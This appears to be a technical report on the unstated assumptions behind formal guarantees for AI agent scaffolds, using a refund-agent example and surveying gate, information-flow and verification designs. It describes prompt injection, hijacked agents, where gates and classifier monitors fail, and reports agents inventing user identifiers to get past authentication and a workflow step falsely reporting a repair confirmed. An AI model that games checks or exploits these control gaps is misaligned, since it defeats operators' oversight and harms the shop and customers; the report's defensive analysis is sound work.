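# Unverified assumptions behind guarantees for AI agent scaffolds: tools, environment models and human approvals

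## What a scaffold guarantee promises and what it takes for granted

An AI agent is a large language model joined to software that lets it act, for example by searching a mailbox, querying a database or paying money out of an account. The model on its own only produces text. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026), a paper on blocking hijacked agents, divides an agent into four parts: the model, a system prompt that sets out its job, a set of tools with descriptions in plain language, and the ordinary code that passes arguments to the tools and returns the results to the model. That code is the scaffold. Engineers write it and can analyse it like any other program, so they can prove theorems about it, but not about the model inside it.

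A model acts through tool calls, which are structured requests containing a tool name and arguments, such as "process refund" with an order number and an amount. The model writes the request, and the scaffold parses it and may execute it. In a careful design, a component called a gate reviews each call before the scaffold executes it, and either allows it, refuses it or sends it to a person. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a gate with its agent platform. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, this gate operates outside the agent's code, intercepts all the traffic that agents send through the platform's gateway and checks each request against written rules.

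AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that a model can reach the outside world only through the software that invokes its tools, so that software is where a control belongs. AWS advises treating the model as an untrusted actor because it can be confidently wrong and is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email the model reads.

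In security engineering, the trusted computing base is the set of all components that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. Anything outside it may fail or turn hostile without breaking the guarantee. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) describes agents that probe a client's websites for weaknesses. The paper explicitly excludes the model from the trusted base, which consists of the gate, the interception points that bring every action to the gate, and the written contract that the gate enforces.

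Other lists are longer. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting an agent's stored memory, includes the parser and the path by which text reaches the user's screen. *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime for agents, includes the human operator at the moment of accepting an approval. Every system with a parser and an approver depends on them, whether or not they are listed, so a long list is not a bad sign.

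### Why the model may output anything

We can treat a run as a sequence of tool calls that the model proposes one at a time. The gate checks each proposed call against the record of calls that have already run. It allows the call and adds it to the record only if the record would still satisfy the rule with that call included.

Before the first proposal, the record is empty and therefore clean, meaning that it breaks no rule. Suppose the record is clean after some number of proposals. If the gate refuses the next one, the record does not change. If the gate allows it, the call has passed the rule's test, so the longer record is clean too. By induction, the record is clean after any number of proposals. The proof uses no facts about where the proposals came from, so it covers a model that is honest, confused or under an attacker's control. David and colleagues prove their main theorem by the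 same induction.

The proof is short because most of the difficulty has moved elsewhere: into the claims that every action reaches the gate as a proposal, and that the record matches what happened in the world. Those claims are the assumptions. A guarantee in general has the form

> If A1, A2, …, An hold, then property P holds on every run.

*Right to History* (2026), a design for tamper-evident records of what agents do, labels its assumptions. A1 is that the core program correctly implements the protocol, A2 is that the hardware works, and A3 is that the agent "may produce arbitrary output". A3 assumes nothing about what the agent will output, so readers can accept it without evidence.

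The guarantee applies to each run separately. If A1 to An are all true on a run, P is also true on that run. If a payment tool behaves as assumed for a million runs and misbehaves on the next, the guarantee covers only the first million. The false assumption doesn't refute the theorem, because the theorem doesn't cover runs where an assumption is false. If P fails on a run and the proof is correct, at least one assumption was false on that run, but the theorem doesn't identify which.

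### The refund agent

An online shop might, for example, have an agent that reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and pays refunds. The shop's engineers have proved the rule "no refund above $500 runs without approval". Refund agents are a common example in this field. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a guide to the rule language behind AWS's gate, uses a refund tool with a $500 limit. McCann (2026), in *Intent-Driven Computing*, a paper from the company Mashin, ran a refund agent on 200 simulated requests. The agent proposed 847 actions. The gate allowed 423, refused 312 and sent 112, about one in eight, to a person for approval.

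Here, "refund" means the total the shop pays back on one order, so the model cannot get around the limit by splitting $900 into two payments of $450. The gate looks up s, the amount the record shows as already repaid, and adds g, the amount it reads in the proposed call. The call runs if s + g ≤ 500 and otherwise waits for approval.

The shop, of course, cares about money and not about s and g. Let S be what the customer has really had back on the order so far, t the amount that the payment tool reads in the call, and p the amount that the tool then pays. Four assumptions connect the gate's numbers to the shop's:

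- A1: the payment tool pays the stated amount, so p = t.
- A2: the gate and the tool read the same amount in the same call, so t = g.
- A3: the recorded order state is current, so S = s.
- A4: an approval on record means that a person read the request and decided to pay it.

Given A1 to A3, any refund that ran without approval satisfies S + p = s + g ≤ 500. Given A4, every larger refund had a real decision behind it. The proof needs only one more assumption, which papers usually do state, that no refund reaches the payment tool without passing through the gate. *Kairos* (2026), for instance, enforces this by running the agent and its tools in an isolated environment. This requires assuming that the isolation layer, the host computer and the gate itself can be trusted.

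Now break the four one at a time.

- Without A1, the gate allows $400, the payment tool retries after a timeout, and the customer receives $400 twice.
- Without A2, the call carries the amount field twice, as 50 and as 5,000, and the gate checks the first value while the tool pays the second.
- Without A3, two refunds of $400 on one order arrive together, the gate checks both against a record that shows nothing repaid, and $800 goes out.
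- Without A4, the model proposes $5,000 on a $50 order and the reviewer, forty requests into the hour, clicks "approve" without reading.

In each of these cases, the proof is valid and the gate did what the engineers proved it would do, but the customer was still overpaid.

InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* recounts AWS's own example of a stale record, in which three transfers of $2,000 arrive at once under a cap of $5,000. A rule that adds up completed transfers finds none and allows all three, whereas one that adds up requested transfers refuses the third. The same problem can develop more slowly across sessions. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a rule can consult the history of only one session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier, so a new session starts a new count. If the shop kept its running total this way,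 a new session would reset s to zero and leave S unchanged.

The AWS documentation has a rule that permits a share sale if a matching approval event, with its "approved" field set to true, appears in the previous hour. The rule checks only what the record contains. In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) verified the core of their own approval gate in Lean, a program that checks formal proofs step by step. They acknowledge that their gate has the same limit, because it checks that an approval exists and uses it up, but not whether the reviewer judged correctly.

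If P required only an approval on record, the proof would not need A4, because nobody would need to have read anything. The other three assumptions can be avoided in the same way. One can narrow P to "no call whose amount field, as the gate parses it, takes the recorded total above 500 passes the gate without an approval record", which requires hardly any assumptions about the payment tool, the order record or the reviewer. But a shop cares about the money itself, and anyone who uses the narrower P to support a claim about money still needs the assumptions that the theorem left out. An assumption is declared if the paper states it, and silent if the claim needs it but nobody wrote it down. Narrowing P reliably produces silent assumptions, so it is better to state P in terms of money and people and count the assumptions it needs.

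### Wrong proof, wrong property, false assumption

When a customer gets money that the shop never meant to pay, there are three quite different things that may have gone wrong.

The proof may be wrong, in that the rule does not follow from the assumptions. Proof assistants such as Lean are good at preventing this, within limits that David and colleagues spell out. Lean checks the derivation, but not claims about a deployment, such as whether the interception points catch everything. It also matters what the theorem is about. Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees* reports that AWS uses Lean-based verification to prove the correctness of its policy language, and AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development* describes a formal model of that language, Cedar, with proofs of its safety and security properties. Those theorems are about the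 language in which a shop writes its refund rule, not about the rule itself, still less about the shop's payment tool.

The guaranteed property may not be the intended one. In an example from AWS's Cedar guide, the stated requirement is to allow refunds of "$500 or less", but the policy tests whether the amount is less than 500, so the gate refuses a refund of exactly $500. A proof that the gate enforces the policy would not catch this error, because the error is in the policy itself.

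*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports a costlier case, in which agents received an over-limit refund request that they should have escalated. With a refund tool that had no limit, they issued a refund in 54 of 60 trials. With a $500 ceiling enforced by the platform, they issued no refund above $500 in 60 trials, but nine trials still ended in an inappropriate partial refund within the limit. The ceiling worked as intended, but preventing those nine refunds would take another rule, such as one requiring the customer's recorded acceptance.

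Because the model is allowed to output anything, it may output the worst thing the rule permits. A hijacked refund agent handling 200 requests a day, each on a separate order, could pay out $100,000 daily without breaking the proved rule. Shivakumar and colleagues make the general point that a gate cannot enforce a requirement missing from its policy.

An assumption may also be false even when the proof is correct and the rule is the intended one. In the *Agenra* design, an agent looks up a recipient's address in a designated directory before it sends a report. If an attacker has taken over the directory, the gate still follows its lookup rule correctly, but the report goes to the attacker.

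When an outcome is unacceptable, a rough test for the cause is whether it would have been acceptable if the tools, records and people had all behaved as the proof assumed. If so, an assumption was false. If not, either the rule held and the shop proved the wrong rule, or the rule was broken and the proof is wrong.

McCann compared his running program with its formal specification on random inputs and found, early on, that the two classified some capabilities differently. Ordinary unit tests had missed this mismatch. Over 70,000 later inputs showed no disagreement. The proof was correct, but applying it to the running program had relied on the false assumption that this was the same program as the one in the theorem.

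The rest of this report covers false assumptions. Unlike the other two failures, they can appear after everyone has finished checking. For example, a payment provider can change its interface at any time, which can make an assumption behind a proof false even though the proof itself is still correct.

### When the model returns to the trusted base

Everything so far relies on a test that plain code can compute, such as whether s + g exceeds 500. Plain code can't determine whether a customer's story is fraudulent, so designers who want a rule about fraud tend to put a classifier in the gate, often a second language model. AWS's gate can call a service that scores content for safety or for signs of a prompt attack, and base its decision on the score.

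In that case a learned model is back in the trusted computing base. *AgentKernel* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, lists this among its limitations because two of its layers are classifiers built on language models that determine which content reaches the agent and which actions it may take. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) places classifiers outside the trusted base, on the grounds that the deterministic part enforces the policy's outcome and guarantees nothing about the classifier.

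Both can be right because they are about different properties. A guarantee that no call runs after the gate has refused it doesn't depend on the classifier, but a guarantee that no fraudulent refund runs depends on the classifier being correct every time, regardless of where it appears in the architecture diagram.

The induction relied on every allowed call satisfying the rule because it had passed the rule's test. That step fails when the test is a classifier, since a call can pass the classifier and still break the rule. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a gate that correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time and leaves the remaining 1% for an attacker to exploit. If attempts were independent, the probability that at least one of a hundred would get through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A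 real attacker would not choose attempts at random, so the probability could be higher.

The classifier is known to err on some inputs, so the theorem can't be rescued by assuming that it never does. We can only measure how well the defense works. Sequeira and colleagues report that their gate, which combines a structural classifier, a list of permitted values and a language model as judge, blocks 94.3% of successful injections on two public test suites. That protection may be well worth having, but the result applies to those test suites and is not a guarantee for every run.

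Adding a classifier need not weaken the rules that plain code can check. In Cedar, a rule that forbids an action always overrides a rule that permits it. If the shop uses the fraud score only to forbid refunds or to send more of them to a person, no classifier error can let an unapproved $600 refund through, so the classifier stays outside the trusted base for the $500 rule. The extra requests go to the approver, however, and A4 depends on that person still reading them.

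## Reading a proof for its assumptions

Some authors number their assumptions. More often, the assumptions are scattered through the paper, with one in a definition, another in the middle of a proof sketch, and a third in the implementation section, where the released software differs from the software in the theorem. A reader who cannot check the proof can still find them all.

### Five steps

1. Copy out the theorem word for word, with every definition it uses.
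2. List each symbol that stands for something outside the scaffold, such as a tool, a record, a person or the model.
3. For each symbol, write down the fact that links it to the real thing.
4. Mark that fact as proved, tested, monitored or merely assumed.
5. Suppose the fact is false, and look for a run on which the property P fails.

A fact counts as proved only if the proof covers the code that actually runs. It counts as tested if someone tried inputs and found no failure, as McCann did with his 70,000 random comparisons. It counts as monitored if software compares the symbol with what it stands for on every run and reacts when they differ. It matters a lot whether that comparison comes before or after the money moves. Any other fact is assumed, however obvious it seems.

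If P can fail in step 5, the theorem needs the fact, and the paper should have stated it as an assumption. If P holds but the shop still loses money, the fact is an unstated assumption behind the shop's claim about money.

The order number in the refund agent's call is a symbol of this sort, and it is easy to overlook. The gate uses it to look up how much the shop has already repaid. The number is supposed to identify an order that belongs to the customer who is writing. Suppose the model makes up a number that happens to match someone else's order. The total refunded on that order stays under $500 and the rule holds, but the shop has refunded the wrong order.

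*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, describes an experiment on customer-service tasks in which a gate stopped up to 94% of non-compliant actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, mainly because they invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks. The reviewers give this finding their lowest certainty rating because it comes from one study with two open-weight models. They also compare seven verification and enforcement systems by the safety problems each covers. Six do nothing to establish that a credential is genuine, and the seventh does so only partly.

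### Capability containment

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) studies skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular job. Each skill has a manifest that declares a set D of capabilities, such as reading files or contacting a web server. The trace τ of a session lists every tool call that the model requests and every effect that the scripts produce. Metere calls a skill contained on a session if Π(τ) ⊆ D, where Π(τ) is the set of capabilities that appear in the trace.

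His main theorem concludes that a skill is contained on every session, given four conditions:

- A sound analysis of the scripts finds no effect outside D.
- The dispatcher, which is the gate in this design, passes only calls whose capability is in D.
- A search through all sessions up to some length K finds no change to the world that is missing from the log.
- The runtime (the software that runs the skill) repeats that log check at regular intervals.

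Copying out the definition of containment exposes a gap in the proof. Metere's trace includes calls that the gate refused, and he states that containment covers them. He also allows the model to request anything. If D contains only web access and a hijacked model requests a payment, the dispatcher correctly refuses. But the request is still in the trace and "pay" is not in D, so the skill is not contained. In the proof sketch, Metere infers that no undeclared call appears in the trace because no undeclared call reaches the outside world, which does not follow.

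So the theorem as written is false. In the previous section's terms, this is a wrong proof, not a false assumption. The theorem is easily repaired by counting only the effects that occurred. An operator would want the repaired property anyway, and the rest of this discussion uses it.

The repaired theorem still depends on the runtime intercepting every call. Metere calls this his only structural assumption about the runtime and says, without offering evidence, that every program which adopts the skill format satisfies it. His proof about the dispatcher also requires that no code path bypasses it, and he proposes checking this "once by inspection or by a separate analyser". Until someone does so for the version in use, this condition should be marked "assumed", because P fails if even one plugin calls the payment service directly. Metere acknowledges the broader assumption that the runtime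 is correct.

The soundness of the script analysis is more troublesome. A sound analyser reports every effect a script can have, though it may also report some that never happen. The theorem is meant for an analyser that uses abstract interpretation, which runs a program on summaries of values (any path in this folder, any address at that site) to cover all inputs together. The released software instead scans the scripts for text patterns. It treats a few constructs that can run arbitrary code, such as Python's `eval`, as capable of any effect.

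A scanner that matches text patterns finds only the spellings it has patterns for. If a script imports Python's `requests` library under another name, a scanner that looks for `requests.get` will miss the call unless someone has written a pattern for that case too. Metere reports that the whole package passes 53 unit tests, but the theorem needs the scanner to be proved correct, not just tested. Operators can plug in a stronger analyser, and each certificate records which analyser produced it, so anyone relying on a certificate should check that record first.

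The length K needs the same scrutiny. Metere takes it from the runtime's buffer, typically about 100 calls, and in his worked example a solver handles that length in seconds. The released code enumerates (|D| + 1)^K traces instead of using a solver. He considers this feasible for up to 10 capabilities and 8 calls, or 11^8 (about 210 million) traces. The worked example, with three capabilities and 100 calls, would require 4^100 (about 10^60). A certificate from the default software can therefore cover only far shorter sessions, and longer ones depend on the runtime's own check.

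The skill in the worked example fetches and summarises web pages, and the analysis usefully found that it was also writing to a cache not declared in its manifest. But once the operator has corrected the manifest and the skill has passed, the runtime stops prompting a person about irreversible calls within the manifest. A false assumption is therefore more serious after certification, because the reviewer who might have noticed it no longer sees those calls.

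Nor does containment limit amounts. A refund skill that declares "pay" is contained whether it pays $5 or $5,000.

Metere's abstract mentions only one gap in the guarantee, the model's freedom to refuse to act, so a reader who stops there will miss three others. To his credit, he lists them later in the paper: the model may leak information in an ordinary message, the world may change between approval and execution, and someone may trick or pressure a person into approving.

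### Proving which agent produced an output

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) considers a different adversary, the company that hosts the agent. A host can swap the model, edit an output, or write one itself and attribute it to the agent. In the VET design, a public identity document lists the agent's model and tools and how to verify each one. Every output comes with a proof π that a run of this agent produced it.

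Let L be the set of outputs that occur in some valid run of the declared agent. The property, which cryptographers call soundness, is that for any cheating host with realistic computing power

> Pr[ the host produces (m, π) with m ∉ L, and the verifier accepts ] is negligible.

Four numbered assumptions precede the theorem. One, Component Integrity, is that each outside service, including the company that runs the language model, "behaves according to its specified interface". For a remote service, the proof is a notarised record of an encrypted web session. An independent notary takes part in the connection without seeing its contents and signs the result. The record shows that a particular server sent a particular reply.

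If the assumption is false, the identity document could name a particular version of GPT-4o while the provider serves a cheaper model from the same address without disclosing it. The record is genuine and the verifier accepts it, but the declared agent did not produce the output, so P fails. Grigor and colleagues were therefore right to declare the assumption, which only the provider can make true.

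The paper defines a tool as a function from strings to strings, so the theorem covers only the request x and the reply r = tool(x), not the payment. Suppose the payment service replies "refunded $400" and pays twice. The reply is authentic and P still holds, but the shop is $400 short. The paper claims only that outputs are authentic, not that the actions behind them are safe. An auditor who treats a verified record as proof of a correct refund is also assuming, probably without writing it down, that the payment tool pays the stated amount.

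VET builds the proof for a whole agent out of proofs for its parts, and the composition theorem states which attackers the result withstands:

> Adv(agent) = Adv(model) ∩ Adv(tool 1) ∩ … ∩ Adv(tool n)

Here Adv(x) is the class of attackers that the proof system for x can withstand. Because the formula takes an intersection, the agent is safe only against attackers whom every part can withstand, and each new part brings its own assumptions. The paper includes a trading agent built to try this out. It gets prices through a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can attest which program it is running, and it proves the model's decisions through a notary. The theorem does not cover an attacker who breaks into the protected area or steals the notary's signing key.

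The paper's limitations section adds that the proofs do not guarantee freshness and that a host can choose which outputs to reveal. This is serious for a trading agent, because a host that dislikes a decision can rerun the agent until it gets one it prefers, then publish that decision with a valid proof. Grigor and colleagues describe real independence from the host as a goal they have not reached. They disclose these limitations about as well as anyone in this field.

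### A step that can succeed

Assumptions can hide in quantifiers as well as in symbols. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the proof checker Lean to verify workflows, which are written plans that give a model one instruction per step. Each step has preconditions, which must hold before it starts, and postconditions, which it should establish. Lean checks that every step's preconditions follow from what earlier steps are supposed to establish.

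The model itself enters through an assumption that the authors call LLMExec. For every step i and every state Π of the available information:

> if Π satisfies the preconditions of step i, then there is a state Π′ that the model can produce from Π and that satisfies the postconditions of step i.

LLMExec requires only that the model can complete each step, however rarely. Suppose a workflow has ten steps and the model succeeds at each one 95% of the time, independently of the others. LLMExec is true throughout, but the whole workflow succeeds with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%. At a success rate of 5% per step, LLMExec would still be true, but the workflow would almost never succeed. The theorem therefore means that each step relies only on what earlier steps were meant to supply, not that a verified workflow will work. Wang and colleagues similarly call such a workflow self-contained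 "with respect to the specified predicates and assumptions".

In the paper's experiments on 50 hard software-repair problems with five models, workflows that passed verification solved 58.27% on average, against 43.47% for workflows that failed it. Verification was thus a good way to choose between workflows (the test used three of each), but the verified ones still failed about four times in ten. In one run of a verified workflow, on a bug in the web framework Django, the step that was supposed to confirm the repair treated it as confirmed while tests were still failing, so the step's postcondition was false.

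A later stage of Lean4Agent found that error by comparing the recorded run with the postconditions. LLMExec therefore counts as "monitored", but only after the run. A check at that point can still stop an unreleased software patch, but not a refund that has already been issued.

The monitor also has a weakness, because it relies on a language model for some checks. The 12 workflows in the main experiments contain 1,460 predicates, the individual conditions that make up the preconditions and postconditions. Ordinary code can check 1,302 of them. A language model judges the other 158 (11%), such as whether a run contains enough evidence that a repair is complete, so for those conditions the trusted computing base again includes the model.

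A language model also wrote the predicates from the plain-language instructions. The authors checked all of them by hand and found 36 errors, a rate of 2.47%, or an average of three per workflow. Of these, 34 were too permissive, which is the dangerous kind of error because a precondition that is too weak can let a bad workflow pass. Correcting all 36 changed none of the verdicts in this sample. Few papers audit their own specifications this way. The appendix also states that the formal part starts only after somebody has described the workflow and written the predicates.

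Larger translations are much less accurate. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language. Its output was syntactically valid 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may well do better. The reviewers put very little confidence in the exact figures, but their conclusion that a checker working from a wrong formula can report no violation in an unsafe plan does not depend on those figures. The words of P, such as "refund" and "approved", therefore belong on the list of symbols in step 2.

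### CaMeL, FIDES and ACE

The review's 38 studies don't include three designs against prompt injection, although the claims made for them are among the more ambitious in the field. All three are meant to stop hostile text from controlling an agent's actions, and each depends on somebody outside the scaffold to specify what is allowed.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduces CaMeL. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A second model, with no access to tools, extracts values from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and who may see it, and checks a policy before each tool call. The guarantee is that untrusted text cannot change the program and that every call satisfies its policy.

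Untrusted text can still change a value inside the program. If the program reads an amount from a customer's message and refunds it, the customer can write "$5,000". The interpreter records that the number came from the message, but it blocks the refund only if someone has written a policy against paying amounts from that source. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that users have to write and maintain these policies, and that users who get too many confirmation requests may stop reading them carefully. Their design also leaves some leaks open. For example, an attacker can infer a private number from how many times a program fetches a web page.

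*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which gives data two labels, one for whether it is trustworthy and one for who may read it. A value computed from several inputs takes the most restrictive of their labels. Under the paper's proposed policies, a consequential call may run only if no untrusted data influenced it, and data may go only to people its label permits.

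These properties concern labels, so the protection they offer depends on whether the labels are right. Suppose a mailbox tool marks all incoming mail as trustworthy. A hidden instruction in an email can then steer a refund without failing any check, because none of the data involved is labeled untrusted. Whoever connects the tool to the agent has to prevent this without help from the proof.

ACE, which Li, Mallick and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, deals with third-party apps that may be malicious. It first writes an abstract plan from the user's request alone. It then matches each step to an installed app, checks the plan against the user's rules about where information may flow, and isolates the apps from each other while the plan runs. A malicious app should therefore be unable to rewrite the plan, but it can still do its own step badly. For example, if the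 plan calls for a currency conversion and the chosen app returns a false rate, the user gets the wrong amount even though the plan is intact.

All three designs assume that the user's request is trustworthy. For the refund agent this is the most worrying assumption, because the person typing the request is the customer, who may be trying to cheat. If the shop passes the customer's message to CaMeL as the user's request, the customer in effect writes the program, and only the policies protect the shop. The shop would do better to supply its own fixed request and treat everything the customer writes as untrusted data, because the theorem's assumption would then hold.

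The table applies the five steps to all six works. Some of the unstated assumptions it lists are needed for the property itself, while others are needed only for a claim about what happens in the world.

| Work | Property | Declared assumptions | Silent assumptions | Who must discharge them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metere (repaired) | No effect occurs outside the skill's declared capabilities | The runtime is correct and intercepts every call; the script analysis is sound | The released text scanner misses no effect | Runtime developer; the operator who chooses the analyser |
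| Grigor and colleagues | A verifier rejects outputs that the declared agent did not produce | Services follow their interfaces; the notary is honest; the cryptography holds | A genuine reply means that the stated effect happened, once | Model and tool providers; the notary; the auditor who relies on the record |
| Wang and colleagues | Each step needs only what earlier steps should establish | Each step can meet its postconditions; the predicates fit the instructions | Each step does meet them on this run | The workflow's author; whoever checks the recorded run |
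| CaMeL | Untrusted text cannot change the program; every call satisfies its policy | The user's request is trustworthy; users write and maintain adequate policies | Tools have only the effects that the policy's author expected | Policy authors; the operator; tool developers |
| FIDES | Untrusted data cannot steer consequential calls; data reaches only permitted readers | The user's request is trustworthy; data and tools carry labels | The labels are right; a tool sends data only where its arguments say | Whoever connects and labels each tool |
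| ACE | Apps cannot change the abstract plan; information flows obey the user's rules | The user's request is trustworthy; the user states the rules | The chosen app does its own step correctly | The user; whoever vets and installs the apps |

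## Where earlier verified systems failed

The five steps can easily leave a reader with more facts marked "assumed" than they have time to test. Verified scaffolds are too new to show which assumptions tend to fail first. But engineers have been proving compilers, operating system kernels and storage systems correct for about twenty years, and others have looked for bugs in those systems.

### Three distributed systems

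*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers and has a machine-checked proof about how consistent the copies stay. The protocols that keep them consistent are notoriously hard to implement.

The researchers read the code and wrote test cases. They also built a fuzzer, a program that exposed the systems to abnormal conditions by duplicating network packets, interrupting disk writes and returning spurious errors from the operating system. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They searched for protocol bugs in particular for more than eight months and found none, but they found 16 bugs elsewhere.

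| System | Interface code | Specification | Verification tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Verdi | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In these systems, interface code is the unverified layer that connects the proved part to the network, the disk and the clients. Fonseca and colleagues note that the buggy components typically have only a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of the trusted computing base. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no interface bugs.

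When a Verdi server restarts, it reads a saved snapshot of its data. If the operating system could not open the file for a temporary reason, such as too many open files, the server treated the snapshot as missing and answered clients as if it had processed nothing before the crash. A refund gate that treats a failed lookup as "nothing repaid yet" has the same bug, which makes A3 (the recorded order state is current) false.

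Chapar's servers accepted duplicate packets and reapplied old updates, sometimes over newer ones. Its developers replied that consistency holds if the communication properties in their model hold. That is correct, but the released server sent updates over UDP, a network protocol that can lose or duplicate packets, so those properties did not hold.

One Verdi bug is harder to classify. A function generated from verified code ran out of stack memory and crashed when a recovering server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof covered what the function computes but not how much memory it needs.

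The specification bug in IronFleet is a case of proving the wrong property. The code made sure that a repeated request ran only once, but the specification didn't require this. The researchers disabled the safeguard by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers said they knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because they had never understood the property to include this requirement. Still, if a shop built its refund system on such a library, a later edit could remove the protection against paying a refund twice, and every proof would still pass.

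When the prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool reported success for any program, including one that asserted "false". The tool stopped reading the verifier's output after the first message, so it missed a second one reporting the crash. IronFleet had shipped the prover with incompatible libraries, which made it crash.

### CompCert

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the processor instructions it produces behave as the source program does, provided that compilation succeeds and the source avoids operations that C leaves undefined. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020), a survey of proof engineering, reports that researchers tested compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs. They found 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used compilers, but none in the verified parts of CompCert.

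It did find bugs in the rest of CompCert, and later users found more. In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) searched the official releases and two derived versions for every place where an error could lead to wrong code. None of the problems they list was in a verified part. Two were in the rules that interpret the source text, a few were in the descriptions of particular processors, and most were in the last stage, where unverified code expands CompCert's internal instructions and prints them as assembly, the text form of processor instructions.

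In one of the derived versions, the printer wrote "and" where the verified part had selected "nand", which gives the opposite result. In CompCert itself, a faulty test in the code for copying memory produced wrong programs on four processor families without warning. Bugs like these survived because few programs use the affected instructions.

Another group of bugs shows how a false assumption can sit harmlessly in a proof for years until someone adds a feature that depends on it. Some of CompCert's internal instructions expand into several real ones that overwrite a register, one of the processor's small storage slots. CompCert's specification lists the registers that each instruction may overwrite, but on several processors the list was incomplete. This seems to have produced no wrong code, because the compiler kept nothing it needed later in the unlisted registers. But a developer could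 have added a standard optimisation that relied on the list and proved it correct, and the compiler would then have produced wrong code.

Monniaux and Boulmé blame bugs in CompCert on ordinary causes: tedious code, no systematic unit tests for the printers, and a specification and its implementation in separate files that developers had to keep consistent by hand. They add that academic researchers pay a lot of attention to removing axioms and to Coq's extractor, which turns proved definitions into runnable code, but that neither axioms nor the extractor had caused a known bug in CompCert.

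### Attackers instead of accidents

In *Mind the Gap*, Bognar, Van Bulck and Piessens (2022) searched for bugs as attackers would, whereas compiler users mostly run into them by chance. They studied two security designs for small embedded processors, both with formal security proofs. Sancus_V protects a region of memory, called an enclave, from the other software on the chip, even when that software interrupts it. VRASED lets a remote party check which software a device is running.

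Bognar and colleagues found numerous attacks that broke properties the designers had proved. Some exploited simple programming errors. A more sophisticated one leaked information through a side channel using direct memory access, which lets a device read or write memory without going through the processor. They trace the attacks to mismatches between model and implementation, attacker capabilities missing from the model, and errors of deduction.

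Bognar and colleagues released patches but warn that these fix only the individual flaws. *Exceptions Prove the Rule*, by Busi, Degano and colleagues, investigates side channels that remained in provably secure interrupt handling, the kind of mechanism that Sancus_V provides. Other designs base their security arguments on VRASED's and may be open to the same attacks, although Bognar and colleagues did not test most of these designs.

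### Two kinds of bug from 2026

Lean, the proof assistant behind several of the scaffold proofs discussed earlier, is also a programming language. According to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026), the Lean developer Kim Morrison built a compression library called lean-zip in about two months, using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Its main theorem is

> inflate(deflate(x, level), M) = x for every input x smaller than M

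Here deflate compresses, inflate decompresses, and M is the largest output that the caller allows. No test suite could establish this for every input.

The April 2026 blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reported on fuzzing the library with 105 million executions. The fuzzer found no memory errors in the library's own code. It did find a buffer overflow, in which a program goes past the end of its allotted memory, in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that the library needs to run. It also crashed the program through a part that had no specification.

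The theorem covers only data that the library itself has compressed. An attacker would send a file that no legitimate compressor produced, and the equation does not constrain what happens when the library decompresses it.

The other kind of bug is in the proof checker. Monniaux and Boulmé thought that such bugs hardly mattered for CompCert. Coq had a critical bug about once a year, but for a bug to do harm, a developer would have to hit it by accident, fail to notice, and end up with a wrong optimisation that testing also missed. That argument is weaker when software writes the proofs. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, in July 2026. Lean accepted it because of a bug in its kernel, the small core that checks every proof. The developers had a fix ready within an hour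 of the formal report.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) showed that a bug in Lean let it accept a tiny false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, whose real formalisation takes millions of lines. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1.

A false theorem about a refund gate would look like any other theorem, so it would not raise the suspicion that a very short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would. An automated search that keeps whatever the checker accepts may well keep a proof that exploits a bug in the checker. Anyone relying on a scaffold proof in Lean should at least rerun the proof on a patched version, and preferably also on one of the independently written kernels that Lean (2026) lists in its presentation slides. This takes little work compared with testing a payment provider.

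### Two readings of the record

One can read these failures as a success for verification. The proofs removed the bugs within their scope, so reviewers know to look for the remaining ones outside it. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, quote Gerwin Klein, who wrote that the proof of the operating system kernel seL4 took 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation" and left attackers and reviewers with the remaining parts.

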